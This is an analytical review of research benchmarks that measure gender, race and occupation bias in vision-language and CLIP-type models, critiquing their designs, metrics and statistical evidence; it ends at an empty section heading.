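FACET and VISOGENDER both use real photographs, and photographs of women and men can differ in more than the appearance of the people in them. Suppose a model recognises 90% of doctors pictured with a stethoscope and 40% of those without one, and does not use gender. If 70% of the men and 40% of the women have a stethoscope, the model's recall will be 75% for men and 60% for women. The 15-point gap would harm women doctors, but it comes from how photographers pictured them, not from the model's use of gender.

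*Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2025) examined how far such differences distort test results, using four sets of real photographs with gender labels: FACET, COCO-gender, MIAP and PHASE. The researchers first checked whether a classifier could guess a person's gender without seeing the person. One version of the photographs blacked out the person and left the background, another replaced the picture with a list of the objects in it, and two more kept only coarse colour or brightness. Each test had equal numbers of women and men, so random guessing would be right half the time.

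| Information left | Accuracy on FACET | Range over the four sets |
|---|---|---|
| List of objects | 70.6% | 70.6–81.3% |
| Background | 62.1% | 58.3–66.3% |
| Colour | 57.0% | 56.3–68.0% |
| Lighting | 49.9% | 49.9–60.1% |

The list of objects could include clothing, such as a skirt, as well as items in a person's surroundings. Still, the background alone gave some information about gender in every set.

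The researchers then altered the pictures slightly and measured bias again. They blacked out 10%, 20% or 30% of the objects, blurred the background, shifted the colours or changed the brightness, each at three strengths. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* also reports that when people judged gender in samples of the most strongly altered pictures, their answers matched the original labels at least 99.5% of the time.

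Six question-answering models then judged the people in the pictures. The 81 questions covered personality, skills and 40 occupations, for example whether someone would be "better suited to be a teacher". The bias score was the share of "yes" answers for men minus the share for women. For five CLIP-type models, the researchers searched gender-balanced sets with neutral texts and measured how far the top 1,000 results departed from equal numbers. They expressed the effect of each alteration as a percentage of the original bias score *M*:

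$$\Delta = 100 \times \left|\frac{M_{\text{original}} - M_{\text{altered}}}{M_{\text{original}}}\right|$$

Even the mildest alterations moved scores by up to 175% for the question-answering models and 43% for the CLIP-type models. At full strength, the largest shifts were 203% and 51%. On FACET, hiding a tenth of the objects changed Qwen2-VL's score by 41%, and lightly blurring the background changed it by 104%. Changing the brightness usually moved scores by less than 10%, which fits the explanation, because lighting is only weakly related to gender in most of these sets.

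The models' ranking also changed when the researchers hid some objects in the pictures. Qwen2-VL went from the least biased of the question-answering models on the original FACET photographs to the second most biased. A developer who picked it for its low bias score might have chosen a model that happened to suit the original photographs.

These percentages can make small changes look large. If a model answers "yes" for men 0.6 percentage points more often than for women, and the gap grows to 1.2 points, the formula gives a shift of 100%. Hirota and colleagues excluded cases with an original score below half a point, but low scores above that cutoff can still produce very large relative changes. Some results also vary erratically. Hiding 10%, 20% and 30% of the objects changed Qwen2-VL's score on FACET by 41%, 2% and 69% respectively, which looks partly like noise.

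The brightness test is also an imperfect comparison, because a modest brightness change removes far less information than blacking out objects. Differences in how well features predicted gender explained only about 10% of the variation in the shifts for question-answering models, and about 29% for CLIP-type models. Hirota and colleagues conclude that current tests measure responses to these other features "rather than actual gender bias". Their evidence supports the weaker claim that the scores reflect both gender bias and responses to other features, in unknown proportions.

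The experiment did not measure recall gaps, so it does not show how much of CLIP's 12.9-point gap for nurses is due to surroundings. A recall gap avoids some of the problem because it compares women and men within one occupation. Objects predict gender across FACET, perhaps partly because soldiers are mostly men and dancers mostly women. Among doctors alone, objects might predict gender much less well. An auditor could check this by repeating the first step of the experiment separately for each class, which seems worth doing before treating any one gap as evidence about gender.

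Hirota and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a collection of photographs free of such differences. Nobody can label every background and colour, and removing everything linked to gender would also remove useful evidence. They recommend publishing each bias score with its average shift under small alterations. In their example, a model with a score of 0.05 that shifts by 10% is more reliably unbiased than one with 0.03 that shifts by 50%. They also suggest combining the two figures:

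$$\beta = \text{bias} \times (1 + \alpha\Delta)$$

α sets the weight given to stability. With α at 1, the first model scores 0.055 and the second 0.045, so the formula ranks the model that the researchers trust less ahead of the other. The ranking matches their judgment only when α is greater than 2. Publishing the two numbers side by side avoids having to choose α. Matched images deal with the differences in surroundings more directly.

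### News photographs and free answers

In *Bias in the Picture*, Narayanan, Khazaie and Raza (2025) tested 15 models with open questions about news photographs from mainstream outlets such as the BBC and Reuters. Open questions are closer to how most people use a question-answering model than choosing from a list or between two pronouns. The set has 1,343 picture-question pairs, each tagged with a topic such as gender, race or occupation. A language model drafted the questions, answers and tags, and five trained annotators checked them. Each tested model gave an answer and a short reason. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then scored the reply for accuracy, faithfulness to the picture and bias, with instructions to penalise any stereotype that the picture did not support.

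The 15 models answered questions about occupation the most accurately but also with the most bias. Their average accuracy was 79% for occupation and 65% for race, and their average bias scores were 21 and 9 out of 100, respectively. InternVL2.5 was right about occupation 91.6% of the time and had a bias score of 29.8 on the same questions. A model can evidently name the job correctly and still add an assumption about the person, which a test of recall would miss.

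A recall gap compares women with men, but the bias score only rates the wording of each reply, so a model could treat the two groups very differently without any single reply looking biased. The score also depends on what GPT-4o classifies as a stereotype. Narayanan and colleagues had people check some of the judgments, but acknowledge that GPT-4o may overstate or understate subtle harms.

*HumaniBench* (Raza, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), a larger project from the same group, relies even more on GPT-4o. It contains about 32,000 questions on news photographs, with tags that again include gender and occupation. GPT-4o drafted the reference answers, which experts then corrected, and it also scored the open-ended replies. It was one of the 15 models tested, so it scored its own open-ended replies against answers it had helped write. Raza and colleagues write that GPT-4o leads in fairness,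 with 61.1%, but their table gives Qwen2.5-7B 63.1%. The fairness score averages results over seven tasks, from translated questions to blurred pictures, and does not isolate how a model labels women and men in the same job.

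## Experiments that change only the person in the picture

Matched images remove the differences in surroundings that complicate tests on real photographs. If a model gives "doctor" a probability of 0.7 for a man in a hospital corridor and 0.5 for a woman in the same corridor, the difference can't be due to the corridor.

Real photographs that differ only in the person shown hardly exist, so researchers create such pictures with image generators. Some experiments treat the occupation in the prompt as the right label, while others leave the occupation open and only compare the model's answers across pictures. Both measure how a person's generated appearance changes a model's answer, but not how often the model mislabels photographs of real workers, such as nurses.

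### Repainting chefs, doctors and pilots

Lui and colleagues varied perceived race and kept the scene fixed. They made their pictures in five steps:

1. The generator Stable Diffusion XL produced 5,000 to 10,000 base pictures for each of five occupations: chef, doctor, pilot, mechanic and firefighter.
2. A question-answering model checked these pictures. The researchers kept those in which it found the right occupation and no distorted limbs, and then took the roughly 2,000 per occupation that it rated most realistic.
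3. Two more models located the person and traced the outline, which gave a mask.
4. Stable Diffusion repainted the masked area four times, with prompts for a Black, Caucasian, Asian and Indian person.
5. FairFace, a classifier of perceived race, checked the results. A set stayed in only if FairFace put all four pictures in the intended groups.

The researchers generated 1,200 sets of pictures for each occupation, or 24,000 pictures in all. Mechanical Turk workers reviewed 4,000 of them. They saw no obvious quality problem in 85.1% and perceived the intended race in 91.0%. Pictures of mechanics had the lowest quality, with 77.4% free of obvious problems.

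The fairness score measures how much the probability of the true label varies within a set. If $p_{ij}$ is that probability for picture *j* of set *i*, and each set has *K* = 4 pictures, the score is

$$F = 1 - \underset{i}{\text{median}}\sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j=1}^{K}(p_{ij}-\bar{p}_i)^2}$$

Suppose a model gives "chef" probabilities of 0.90, 0.84, 0.88 and 0.86 for the four versions of one picture. The mean is 0.87 and the squared deviations sum to 0.0020. Dividing by three and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of about 0.026. If this were the median set, the model would score 0.974.

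The researchers tested three versions of CLIP, along with FLAVA, a similar model trained on less data. Each model chose first from the easy list of labels and then from the lists of closely related jobs.

| Model | Score, easy labels | Score, close rivals | Accuracy, close rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAVA | 0.990 | 0.983 | 90.1% |
| CLIP (OpenAI) | 0.983 | 0.884 | 68.6% |
| CLIP (LAION-2B) | 0.998 | 0.849 | 79.8% |
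| CLIP (LAION-400M) | 0.997 | 0.835 | 75.1% |

Scores on easy labels are nearly equal partly because of a ceiling effect. When a model gives "chef" more than 99% for all four faces, the scores have almost no room to vary. Adding a close rival label such as "line cook" removes that ceiling.

The score can also mislead. A model that gave each of eight labels 12.5% for every picture would score a perfect 1. Because the overall score is a median, it can hide poor results on a whole occupation. FLAVA scored only 0.728 on doctors, the lowest figure for any of these models on any occupation, but doctors make up a fifth of the sets and barely affect its overall score. Two repaintings from the same prompt would show different people, so even a model unaffected by race would show some variation. Repainting each picture four times with the same race would show how much of the 0.116 deviation for OpenAI's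 CLIP comes from such differences.

Accuracy by group is better evidence, because random differences between repaintings tend to average out over thousands of pictures. When the list included the close alternatives, accuracy was 6.09 percentage points lower for Black faces than for white faces, 3.21 points lower for East Asian faces and 3.20 points lower for Indian faces.

OpenAI's CLIP and the LAION-400M version also recognised Black chefs 10 to 13 percentage points less often than white ones. Compared with white chefs, these two models together labelled Black chefs "line cook" 104% more often, East Asian chefs 72% more often and Indian chefs 57% more often. All three CLIP models were 10 to 24 points less accurate for Black doctors than for white ones. However, the LAION-400M version was 12 points more accurate for East Asian and Indian doctors than for white ones.

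### Twenty ambiguous jobs

Fraser and Kiritchenko built their PAIRS pictures with Midjourney, another image generator. They prompted for a scene until they had a good picture, then used the program's "variation" command with a changed prompt until they had four nearly identical scenes, one each with a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman. They checked the results by hand. The set has 50 scenes, 20 of them about occupations.

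Each of these 20 scenes has two possible answers. In 19 scenes, these are jobs with different shares of women in the American workforce, and in the last they are science student and arts student. A person in uniform near an aeroplane could be a pilot (7.5% women) or a flight attendant (81.3%). A person in an apron could be a chef or a baker, and a person with a headset could be a systems administrator or a receptionist. Some of the pairs are weaker. Crossing guards are 48.6% women, so the label is hardly a female stereotype, and "taxi driver or model" is an odd question about a person standing in front of a taxi.

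The researchers asked four models the question three times per picture, telling them to choose only one. The male-dominated job scored +1 and the female-dominated job −1. A refusal or any other job scored 0. For each model, they averaged the scores separately for 120 answers about men and 120 about women. If a model gave the male-dominated job 70 times, the female-dominated one 40 times and something else 10 times, the average would be (70 − 40)/120, or 0.25. The bias is the difference between the averages for men and women.

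All four models leaned more towards the male-dominated jobs for men than for women, and the difference was statistically significant in each. Scenes with scrubs, headsets or restaurants produced some of the clearest stereotyped answers, but each scene has only four pictures. The 120 answers per gender come from 40 pictures, each used three times, and repeating a question about the same picture adds little new evidence. PAIRS is therefore good evidence that these 2023 models were biased, but not a reliable measure of how large the bias was.

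Such a score can improve without the model becoming less biased. In *LVLM-Compress-Bench*, Kundu, Bhiwandiwalla and colleagues (2025) reran PAIRS on newer LLaVA models after compressing them, or storing their numbers with fewer bits to save memory. Cruder kinds of compression greatly reduced the gender gap in occupations, but the researchers attribute most of this to wrong answers rather than a real reduction in bias. A good compression method left the bias about the same.

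### From 20 job pairs to 486

Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2024) built a larger test, *GenderBias-VL*, by automating nearly every step. ChatGPT wrote prompts for men and women in 248 occupations, Stable Diffusion XL generated the pictures, and InstructPix2Pix edited them using instructions such as "turn her into a male". Other software then discarded pictures that did not show exactly one person of the intended gender.

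For the answers, the researchers paired male-dominated occupations with female-dominated ones that CLIP rated as similar, such as chief executive and executive secretary. This gave 486 pairs covering 177 occupations, and 34,581 pairs of questions that differ only in the gender of the person pictured.

For each occupation *o*, the bias is the average change in the probability of the right answer between the man and the woman:

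$$\text{bias}(o) = \text{mean}\left[P(o \mid \text{man}) - P(o \mid \text{woman})\right]$$

The figure for a pair combines the male-dominated job *m* and the female-dominated job *f*:

$$B = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\text{bias}(m) - \text{bias}(f)\right]$$

Suppose a model given pictures of pilots assigns "pilot" 0.80 for men and 0.60 for women, a bias of 0.20. For pictures of flight attendants, it assigns "flight attendant" 0.50 for men and 0.80 for women, a bias of −0.30. The two biases are 0.50 apart, and *B* is half of that, or 25 points. Xiao and colleagues list this pair among their most biased results, at 25.4 points. Dentist paired with dental hygienist scored 37.3 points, and chief executive paired with executive secretary scored 34.0.

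These are extremes. Across 15 open models, the average size of *B* was 3.4 points in the main version of the test. In that version the question also named the person's gender ("What is the female's occupation in this image?"), so the words changed along with the picture. A second version asked about "the person" and changed only the picture, and the average was nearly the same, at 3.2 points. The table gives some results from the second version. "Order effect" is how much accuracy changes when the two answers swap places.

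| Model | Accuracy | Order effect | Average bias | Largest bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 52% | 96 | 1.6 | 11.3 |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 69% | 57 | 3.4 | 17.6 |
| InstructBLIP | 78% | 14 | 3.2 | 18.0 |
| InternLM-XC2 | 78% | 8 | 7.2 | 37.8 |
| RLHF-V | 71% | 19 | 10.5 | 33.1 |

LLaVA-1.5-7B has the lowest bias in the table because it almost always picked the answer in the same position, whatever the picture showed. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models become more biased as they become more capable, and think this is probably inevitable. I would be more cautious, partly because a model that can't do the task has little opportunity to show a bias. Among the models that could do it, accuracy alone doesn't explain the differences in bias, since InstructBLIP and InternLM-XC2 are equally accurate but one has less than half the bias of the other.

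The direction of the bias mostly matched the gender mix of the American workforce, with an average correlation of 0.68 between a model's lean and an occupation's gender mix. There were some exceptions, such as financial managers. The occupation is female-dominated in the statistics, but InstructBLIP treated it as the more masculine one in eight of its ten pairs, which looks more like a stereotype than a learned base rate.

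The researchers also tested the CLIP-type encoders inside some of these models. The encoders were more biased than the full models, but their bias across job pairs correlated only weakly with that of the full models (0.26 on average). A model's bias when only the picture changed correlated much more strongly with its bias when only the wording changed (0.77). So the language model probably contributes much of the bias that a matched-image test measures.

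Two commercial models, GPT-4o and Gemini-Pro, answered questions on only the ten most biased pairs. Both showed bias, and Gemini-Pro's was nearly three times as large as GPT-4o's. In the December 2025 journal version, Xiao and colleagues extended the test to 19 open models and again found widespread gender bias.

### Two people side by side

A different design shows the model two people at once and asks it to choose between them. For *VIGNETTE*, Raj, Wei and colleagues (2026) built more than 30 million such pictures with FLUX, another image generator. The people vary in gender, race, age, religion, nationality and other traits, and each is doing one of 75 activities, such as cooking or programming. One group of questions asks who should fill a role, for example who the user should hire as a cook.

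The 30 million is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers made the pairs from about 24,700 generated pictures of single people, one for each combination of identity, activity and gender. If the one picture of a male plumber cooking looks unappetising, it will count against plumbers in every pair that contains it. The two pictures in a pair also come from separate generations, so their kitchens differ. This makes the comparison less tightly controlled than in PAIRS or with the repainted chefs.

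In the main test of three open models, Raj and colleagues report that plumbers and pastors were among the people the models chose least often for roles. The models also made more mistakes about chefs and coal miners than about doctors and pilots when asked who was in the picture or what that person was doing.

The table shows how often two models chose a person from each group for two kinds of role, in a smaller comparison that used generated pictures.

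| Group (women / men) | Llama 3.2, cooking | Llama 3.2, programming | GPT-5.2, cooking | GPT-5.2, programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 23% / 21% | 4% / 8% | 31% / 40% | 29% / 10% |
| White | 50% / 52% | 38% / 29% | 40% / 60% | 23% / 31% |
| East Asian | 35% / 46% | 60% / 67% | 58% / 44% | 69% / 44% |
| Hispanic | 48% / 46% | 71% / 65% | 38% / 31% | 31% / 19% |
| Indian | 94% / 85% | 77% / 81% | 40% / 31% | 23% / 17% |

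Llama 3.2's choices depended mostly on race. It picked Indian women for cooking roles four times as often as Black women, while the rates for women and men of the same race never differed by much more than ten points. GPT-5.2 had larger gender gaps, but they favored women in some cases and men in others. The percentages are all multiples of 1/48, so each group probably appeared 48 times, which would give each percentage a margin of error of up to 14 points.

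The researchers don't discuss how often each model chose one person from a pair, but this can be estimated from the totals. Llama 3.2's rates add up to exactly the total expected if it chose one person every time. GPT-5.2's rates imply that it did so in only about 83% of the cooking pairs and 59% of the programming pairs. For Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, the figures are about 43% and 28%. The other answers were presumably "both", "none" or a refusal. If so, the newer commercial models often declined to pick one person based on looks, but still picked unevenly when they did.

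Raj and colleagues also ran a broader trial of GPT-5.2, two Gemini 3 models and the open model Qwen3-VL-30B, on 100 pairs of people cooking. Qwen3-VL rarely chose mechanics or trash collectors, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash differed on professors and maids. But 100 pairs show only 200 people, and the full list has 167 identities, so most identities can have appeared only a few times. A "very low" selection rate for mechanics may mean that a mechanic appeared once and wasn't chosen. The trial shows that uneven choices persist in newer models, but it provides little evidence about which occupations are at a disadvantage.

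### Whether the generator supplies the stereotype

Image generators learn from the same kind of web pictures as the models being tested, so a generator asked for a female version of a chief executive might draw someone younger, with more make-up and a softer suit. A model that answers "secretary" may be responding to the suit rather than to the person's gender. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* avoided generative editing for this reason.

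Most of the people in Lui and colleagues' pictures looked male, and repainting sometimes changed a person's apparent gender along with their race. If that happened more often for one race, part of the measured race gap would be due to gender. The researchers generated a smaller set, half men and half women, with the gender stated in every prompt, and the four models ranked in the same order of fairness. This supports the ranking but doesn't directly confirm the 6.09-point gap for Black faces, which is the more important result.

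The automatic filters add their own bias. FairFace keeps only faces that it can classify as intended, and the gender filter in GenderBias-VL does the same with CLIP. Both probably remove people who look less typical of their group, so the results apply best to people whose race or gender is obvious and may overstate the effect for everyone else.

In another test with 100 pairs, Raj and colleagues tried a second generator, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, and found broadly similar patterns. But two generators trained on similar pictures could easily share a stereotype.

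Their more ambitious check compared generated pictures with real photographs of people cooking and programming. The results agree too closely for two different sets of pictures. For Llama 3.2, all 20 selection rates match to within 0.01 percentage points, which is not believable. The one big discrepancy for GPT-5.2, 3.75% against 43.75%, looks like a dropped digit. Until someone explains these figures, they can't count as evidence that generated pictures are a good substitute for real ones.

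### Edits that change too much

Even an unbiased generator may change more than the researcher wanted. The mask in Lui and colleagues' method covers the whole person, including clothes, so the chef's jacket gets repainted too. A looser or greyer jacket might suggest a line cook. For each non-white group, the researchers examined ten sets per occupation in which a model had labelled the white version correctly and the other version wrongly. The two pictures looked alike in most sets, so the researchers think the model is more likely than the generator to have caused the errors. Their judgement is sensible, but people are not good at spotting the small differences that can change an image model's label.

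Fraser and Kiritchenko acknowledge that they couldn't avoid minor differences in the background, but argue that it is also a problem if tiny, irrelevant changes are enough to increase a model's bias. This is a fair criticism of the model, but it doesn't help establish that gender caused the difference. With 40 pictures per gender, accidental differences may not cancel out.

GenderBias-VL deals with one part of this problem by editing in both directions, turning men into women and women into men. Suppose editing always makes a picture slightly worse and lowers the right answer's score by five points. The first kind of edit would then overstate the male advantage by five points and the second would understate it by five, so with equal numbers of each, the errors cancel. A change that always accompanies one gender, such as the editor putting every woman in lighter clothes, would not cancel.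 VIGNETTE had a more basic fault, since its human reviewers could tell which person was which in only 951 of 1,200 pairs.

### Whether forced choice creates the bias

All of these experiments have the model choose from a short list of answers, often one male-dominated job and one female-dominated job, so the bias they find might not appear when the model answers open-ended questions.

Forced choice can magnify a small gender gap, but it can't create one, because the question is the same for the man and the woman. Suppose a model gives "doctor" a probability of 51% for the man and 49% for the woman, a difference of two points. If the model always returns the more likely answer, it will return "doctor" every time for the man and never for the woman. Xiao and colleagues measured bias in both probabilities and final answers. For InstructBLIP in the picture-only test, the average bias was 3.2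 points in probabilities and 5.7 in final answers, and the largest bias was 18 points in probabilities and 40 in final answers. The final-answer measure is closer to what a user sees when a system has to return one label, as zero-shot classifiers do.

The wording of the answer options also matters. VIGNETTE's options named the people's identities in the text. When Raj and colleagues replaced these names with "the left person" and "the right person", many selection rates stayed about the same, but several shifted sharply or reversed. The researchers attributed some of these changes to models confusing left and right. They also tested Llama 3.2 with two other phrasings of the role question, and it gave the same answer to all three versions 66% of the time.

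Forced-choice questions can also miss a bias. Fraser and Kiritchenko showed their four models ten scenes with a possible criminal reading. For a person in an orange jumpsuit, for example, they asked whether this was a plumber or a prisoner. Over the ten scenes, none of the models treated Black and white people significantly differently. The researchers then asked for descriptions and stories about the same pictures. For the Black man in the jumpsuit, all four models used words such as "prisoner", "inmate" or "criminal" unusually often. Three models did so for the white man and none did for the white woman. One model described her as a hard worker and professional.

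## Tests where the picture does not show the occupation

Fraser and Kiritchenko's pictures showed clues to the occupation, such as scrubs or a headset. Other tests give a model only a face, or an everyday photograph of someone who may not be at work, and ask for an occupation. No answer is correct, so researchers can't measure accuracy or recall. A single answer isn't evidence of bias either, because a model that answers "teacher" for one woman may answer "teacher" for everybody. Researchers can learn only from differences between groups, and only if the groups' pictures are otherwise alike.

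### Ranking faces against an occupation

The simplest test works like photo search. A researcher takes a collection of faces with equal numbers from each demographic group and a text such as "a photo of a surgeon". A CLIP-type model ranks the faces by how well they match the text, and the researcher counts how many from each group appear in the first 100.

Suppose the collection has 100,000 faces, half of them women, and the 100 faces ranked highest for "surgeon" are 68 men and 32 women. If the ranking had nothing to do with gender, the number of men would fall between 40 and 60 about 95% of the time, so 68 is very unlikely to be chance. With seven racial groups of equal size, each group would get about 14 of the 100 places, and a count from 7 to 21 would be unremarkable.

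But even a weak association can produce a lopsided top 100. The first 100 of 100,000 faces are the top 0.1%, and a small difference in averages has its largest effect at the extremes. Suppose the scores of men and women both follow a bell curve, and the men's average is higher by a fifth of a standard deviation. About two-thirds of the top 100 will then be men. Yet if one man and one woman are chosen at random, the man will have the higher score only 56% of the time.

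The test also removes everything that would normally decide the ranking. In an ordinary photo search, a picture of an operating theatre would probably rank above a plain portrait, whoever the portrait showed. The results are therefore a poor guide to what such a search would return, although they may be a better guide for collections of portraits, such as staff directories.

### Surgeons, nurses and speech therapists

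Siddiqui, Nadeem and colleagues ran this test on 33 healthcare roles in *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females* (2025). Fourteen of the roles are kinds of doctor, 13 are nursing, technical or emergency roles, and six are other hospital jobs, such as receptionist, guard and cleaner. The faces came from FairFace, a collection of 108,501 pictures labelled by perceived race, gender and age. They tested two versions of OpenAI's CLIP and two larger models from OpenCLIP, an open project that trained on the web collection LAION-2B. The table gives averages over the four models' top 100 faces.

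| Role | Women | Largest racial group |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 32% | Indian (33%) |
| Cardiologist | 18% | Indian (34%) |
| Dermatologist | 51% | Indian (21%) |
| Nurse | 96% | Latino (24%) |
| Midwife | 94% | Black (39%) |
| Speech therapist | 80% | White (30%) |
| Ambulance driver | 9% | Indian (31%) |

The paper's title overstates these results. Indian faces were the largest group among the surgeons, but only a third of them, so Indian men made up at most a third. White women were at most 30% of the speech therapists.

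Indian faces also led for roles other than surgeon. In one of the OpenCLIP models, they were the largest group for 28 of the 33 roles, and on average they made up 32% of the ward attendants. The models may favour these faces for healthcare jobs in general, or for any text that begins with "Photo of a". Ranking the same faces against "Photo of a person" would have helped to separate these possibilities.

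The gender results are more convincing for the most stereotyped roles. In all four models, at least 90% of the faces returned for "nurse" were women, and at least 88% of those for "ambulance driver" were men. For other roles, the models differed widely. Men were 78% of the faces returned for "dermatologist" in one version of OpenAI's CLIP and 24% in the other, and 81% and 13% in the two OpenCLIP models. None of the four was near balance, although their average was 49%, so auditing one model is evidently a poor way to predict how another will treat dermatologists. The two OpenAI models learned from the same 400 million pictures, so the training data alone can't explain the difference between them.

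Siddiqui and colleagues summarise each result with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. If *p* holds the shares of each group in the top 100, *b* holds equal shares and *m* is the average of the two, the score is

$$\text{Bias}(p, b) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(b \,\|\, m), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

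Equal shares score 0. The average gender split scores about 0.02 for surgeons and 0.15 for nurses. The score doesn't show which gender is in the majority, so 68% women would score the same as 68% men.

The researchers give log 2, or 0.69, as the score's upper limit, but the score stays well below that because it compares results with equal shares. A top 100 with only one gender scores 0.22, one with a single age group scores 0.32, and one with a single racial group scores 0.48. The gender, age and race scores are therefore not on the same scale, which weakens the finding that age bias was the strongest of the three.

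A more basic problem with that finding is its baseline, which gives a third of the places to each age group (0–19, 20–49 and 50 or over). To get a perfect score for "surgeon", a model would have to fill a third of its places with children and teenagers, but returning mostly adults is hardly a bias in this case.

### Asking for an occupation and a reason

Question-answering models can also explain their answers. *How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models* (Desai, Roy and Chakraborty, 2025) is a student abstract for the 2026 conference of the AI association AAAI. It tested five open models (Gemma 3, two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL and two of LLaVA-1.5) on 420 FairFace pictures of adults, 30 for each gender in each of seven racial groups. The models had to choose from 32 labels, which included "homemaker" and "criminal" as well as ordinary jobs. The prompt included the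 instruction to "select a label despite the limited context", so a model that followed instructions could not abstain.

The models chose "homemaker" and "social worker" more often for women, and "criminal" and "business owner" more often for men. Indian women were labeled "homemaker" and "social worker" more often than women in any other group. These patterns are plausible, but with 30 faces per group, a few unusual pictures could change the ranking of the groups.

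In a second version of the prompt, the models also had to give a reason. The skew remained, though some of its peaks were lower. As an example, the researchers cite a fall from 8 to 5 in the count for "criminal", which could easily be chance.

The models sometimes gave the same reason for different labels. The smallest Qwen model labelled a smiling man an engineer and a smiling woman a homemaker, and gave the smile as its reason both times. The smile can't explain why the labels differed. Desai and colleagues suggest that other features of the picture may determine the label, and that the model may produce its explanation afterwards. The same Qwen model labelled a man in a turban a criminal and gave the turban as its reason, while the larger LLaVA model gave a turban as a reason for "homemaker".

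These are selected examples, so they show that such explanations occur but not how often. The researchers also suggest that larger models reason better, partly because the largest one linked a man's open mouth to singing, but one photograph is very little evidence for that.

Desai and colleagues argue that cropped faces leave out the context, so any stereotyped answer must come from the model's own bias. Their examples don't quite support this, because cropping to the face removes most of the scene but can leave clothing and objects near the head. One picture shows a person speaking into a microphone, and the models' explanations mention a pink shirt, a hat and a uniform.

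### Everyday photographs of people who agreed to take part

FairFace's labels are other people's guesses, and the people pictured didn't volunteer for tests like these. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) introduces FHIBE, a dataset that avoids both problems. It has 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Sony's research arm, Sony AI, paid data vendors to recruit the participants, who agreed to this use of their pictures and can withdraw them at any time. The vendors' images cost about $308,500, and checking, legal work and a data platform added around $450,000.

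Participants described themselves. The researchers asked for pronouns because these are more public than gender identity or sex, which can be risky for some people to disclose. They asked for ancestry by region because racial categories differ between countries. Paying participants created a risk that some would submit pictures of strangers, so the researchers removed 3,848 suspicious images. They then searched online for 400 of the remaining people, found 14, and removed them too. A few per cent of the people they did not search for may therefore also be strangers whose pictures someone else submitted.

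Self-description is the right basis for identifying who a model harms, but the model can use only appearance. Xiang and colleagues found that CLIP often misclassified the gender of people whose hair didn't fit the stereotype, such as men with long hair. If a model classifies a woman as a man and labels her accordingly, FHIBE still counts the answer under "she". Differences between pronoun groups may therefore understate how much perceived gender affects a model's answers.

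The researchers put questions about every photograph to BLIP-2, a question-answering model from 2023. They tried three ways of asking about occupation, and the supplement to *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* gives the share of pictures for which the model returned any text:

| Question | Pictures with an answer |
|---|---|
| What is this person's job? | 63.3% |
| What work does this person do? | 53.4% |
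| What is this person's occupation? | 41.8% |

The researchers kept the question wording that got the most answers. It did not mention gender, ancestry or crime. Some answers were harmless, such as "teacher". Others were "prostitute", "drug dealer" and "thief", which followed stereotypes about particular pronoun and ancestry groups.

The model gave no answer for 36.7% of the pictures, but this does not show that it was being cautious. Replacing "occupation" with "job" raised the share of pictures it answered by 21 percentage points, which should not happen if it was avoiding guesses.

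FHIBE's photographs are not matched across groups, so some groups may appear more often in certain types of scene. The dataset covers 16 types, including workplaces, shops and farms. If a model answered "farmer" more often for people of one ancestry, the reason could be that more of them were photographed in fields. That explanation is much less plausible for "thief" or "prostitute", labels that an everyday photograph rarely supports. Participants recorded the type of scene, so an auditor could compare answers within each type.

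Xiang and colleagues also asked BLIP-2 a more hostile question, "What is this person convicted of?", and it answered for 36.3% of the pictures. They counted an answer as toxic if it contained a listed word such as "murder", "theft" or "criminal", and found toxic answers more often for people of African or Asian ancestry, people with darker skin and people who use "he". Almost any direct answer names a crime, so the count largely measures how often the model answered as if the person had been convicted. It is still harmful if the model does this more often for some groups than for others.

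### Questions with "cannot be determined" among the answers

BLIP-2 had to decline without being given an option to do so. *SB-Bench*, a test by Narnaware, Vayani and colleagues (2025), always includes an answer such as "cannot be determined", which is always correct. Its 7,500 questions come from BBQ, an earlier set of text questions about social stereotypes. In one, a man and a woman are late for a board meeting, and the model is asked who chaired the board. Another asks which of two neighbours, one blind and one with glasses, works as a developer.

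To turn these into questions about pictures, the researchers used a language model to write search queries and to replace descriptions in the text with phrases like "the people in the image". They found real photographs on the web, and when no photograph showed the right two people together, they joined two side by side. Most of the questions are about traits such as honesty or intelligence, so the overall scores are only indirect evidence about occupations.

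The bias score is in effect the share of questions for which a model picked one of the people. It was 90.9% for Molmo-7B, 62.0% for InternVL2-8B and 10.8% for GPT-4o. On the gender questions alone, it ranged from 80.4% for Molmo to 5.6% for GPT-4o. A model that chose between the two people at random would score 100%, so the score measures how often a model guesses, not whether its guesses follow stereotypes.

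Rezaei, Asgary and Jalili Sabet (2026), in *Melange*, measured the two separately. They also started from BBQ, but they generated the pictures and matched the two people on age, gender and race, except for the trait being tested. They gave 23 open models 12,640 scenarios, each with ten pictures, and also asked them the same questions in text alone. The table shows how often some of the models chose "unknown".

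| Model | Text only | Picture |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 48% | 7% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 85% | 57% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 91% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 95% | 85% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 94% | 80% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 96% | 54% |

Every model abstained less with pictures, by 29 percentage points on average. Across all 23 models, abstention with pictures ranged from 3% to 85%. When the models picked someone in a picture, the choice matched the stereotype about 73% of the time, compared with near 50% expected from an unbiased model.

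In a separate check, seven models each identified the person with the trait in question at least 90% of the time, so failure to recognize the trait doesn't explain the guessing. These included LLaVA-OneVision-7B, which almost never abstained. Narnaware and colleagues had found that larger models guessed less in all four families they tested, but guessing increases with size in the InternVL3.5 rows above, so size doesn't explain it either. The two Qwen3.6 models, from the same release, differ by 26 points.

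### Whether anyone should ask

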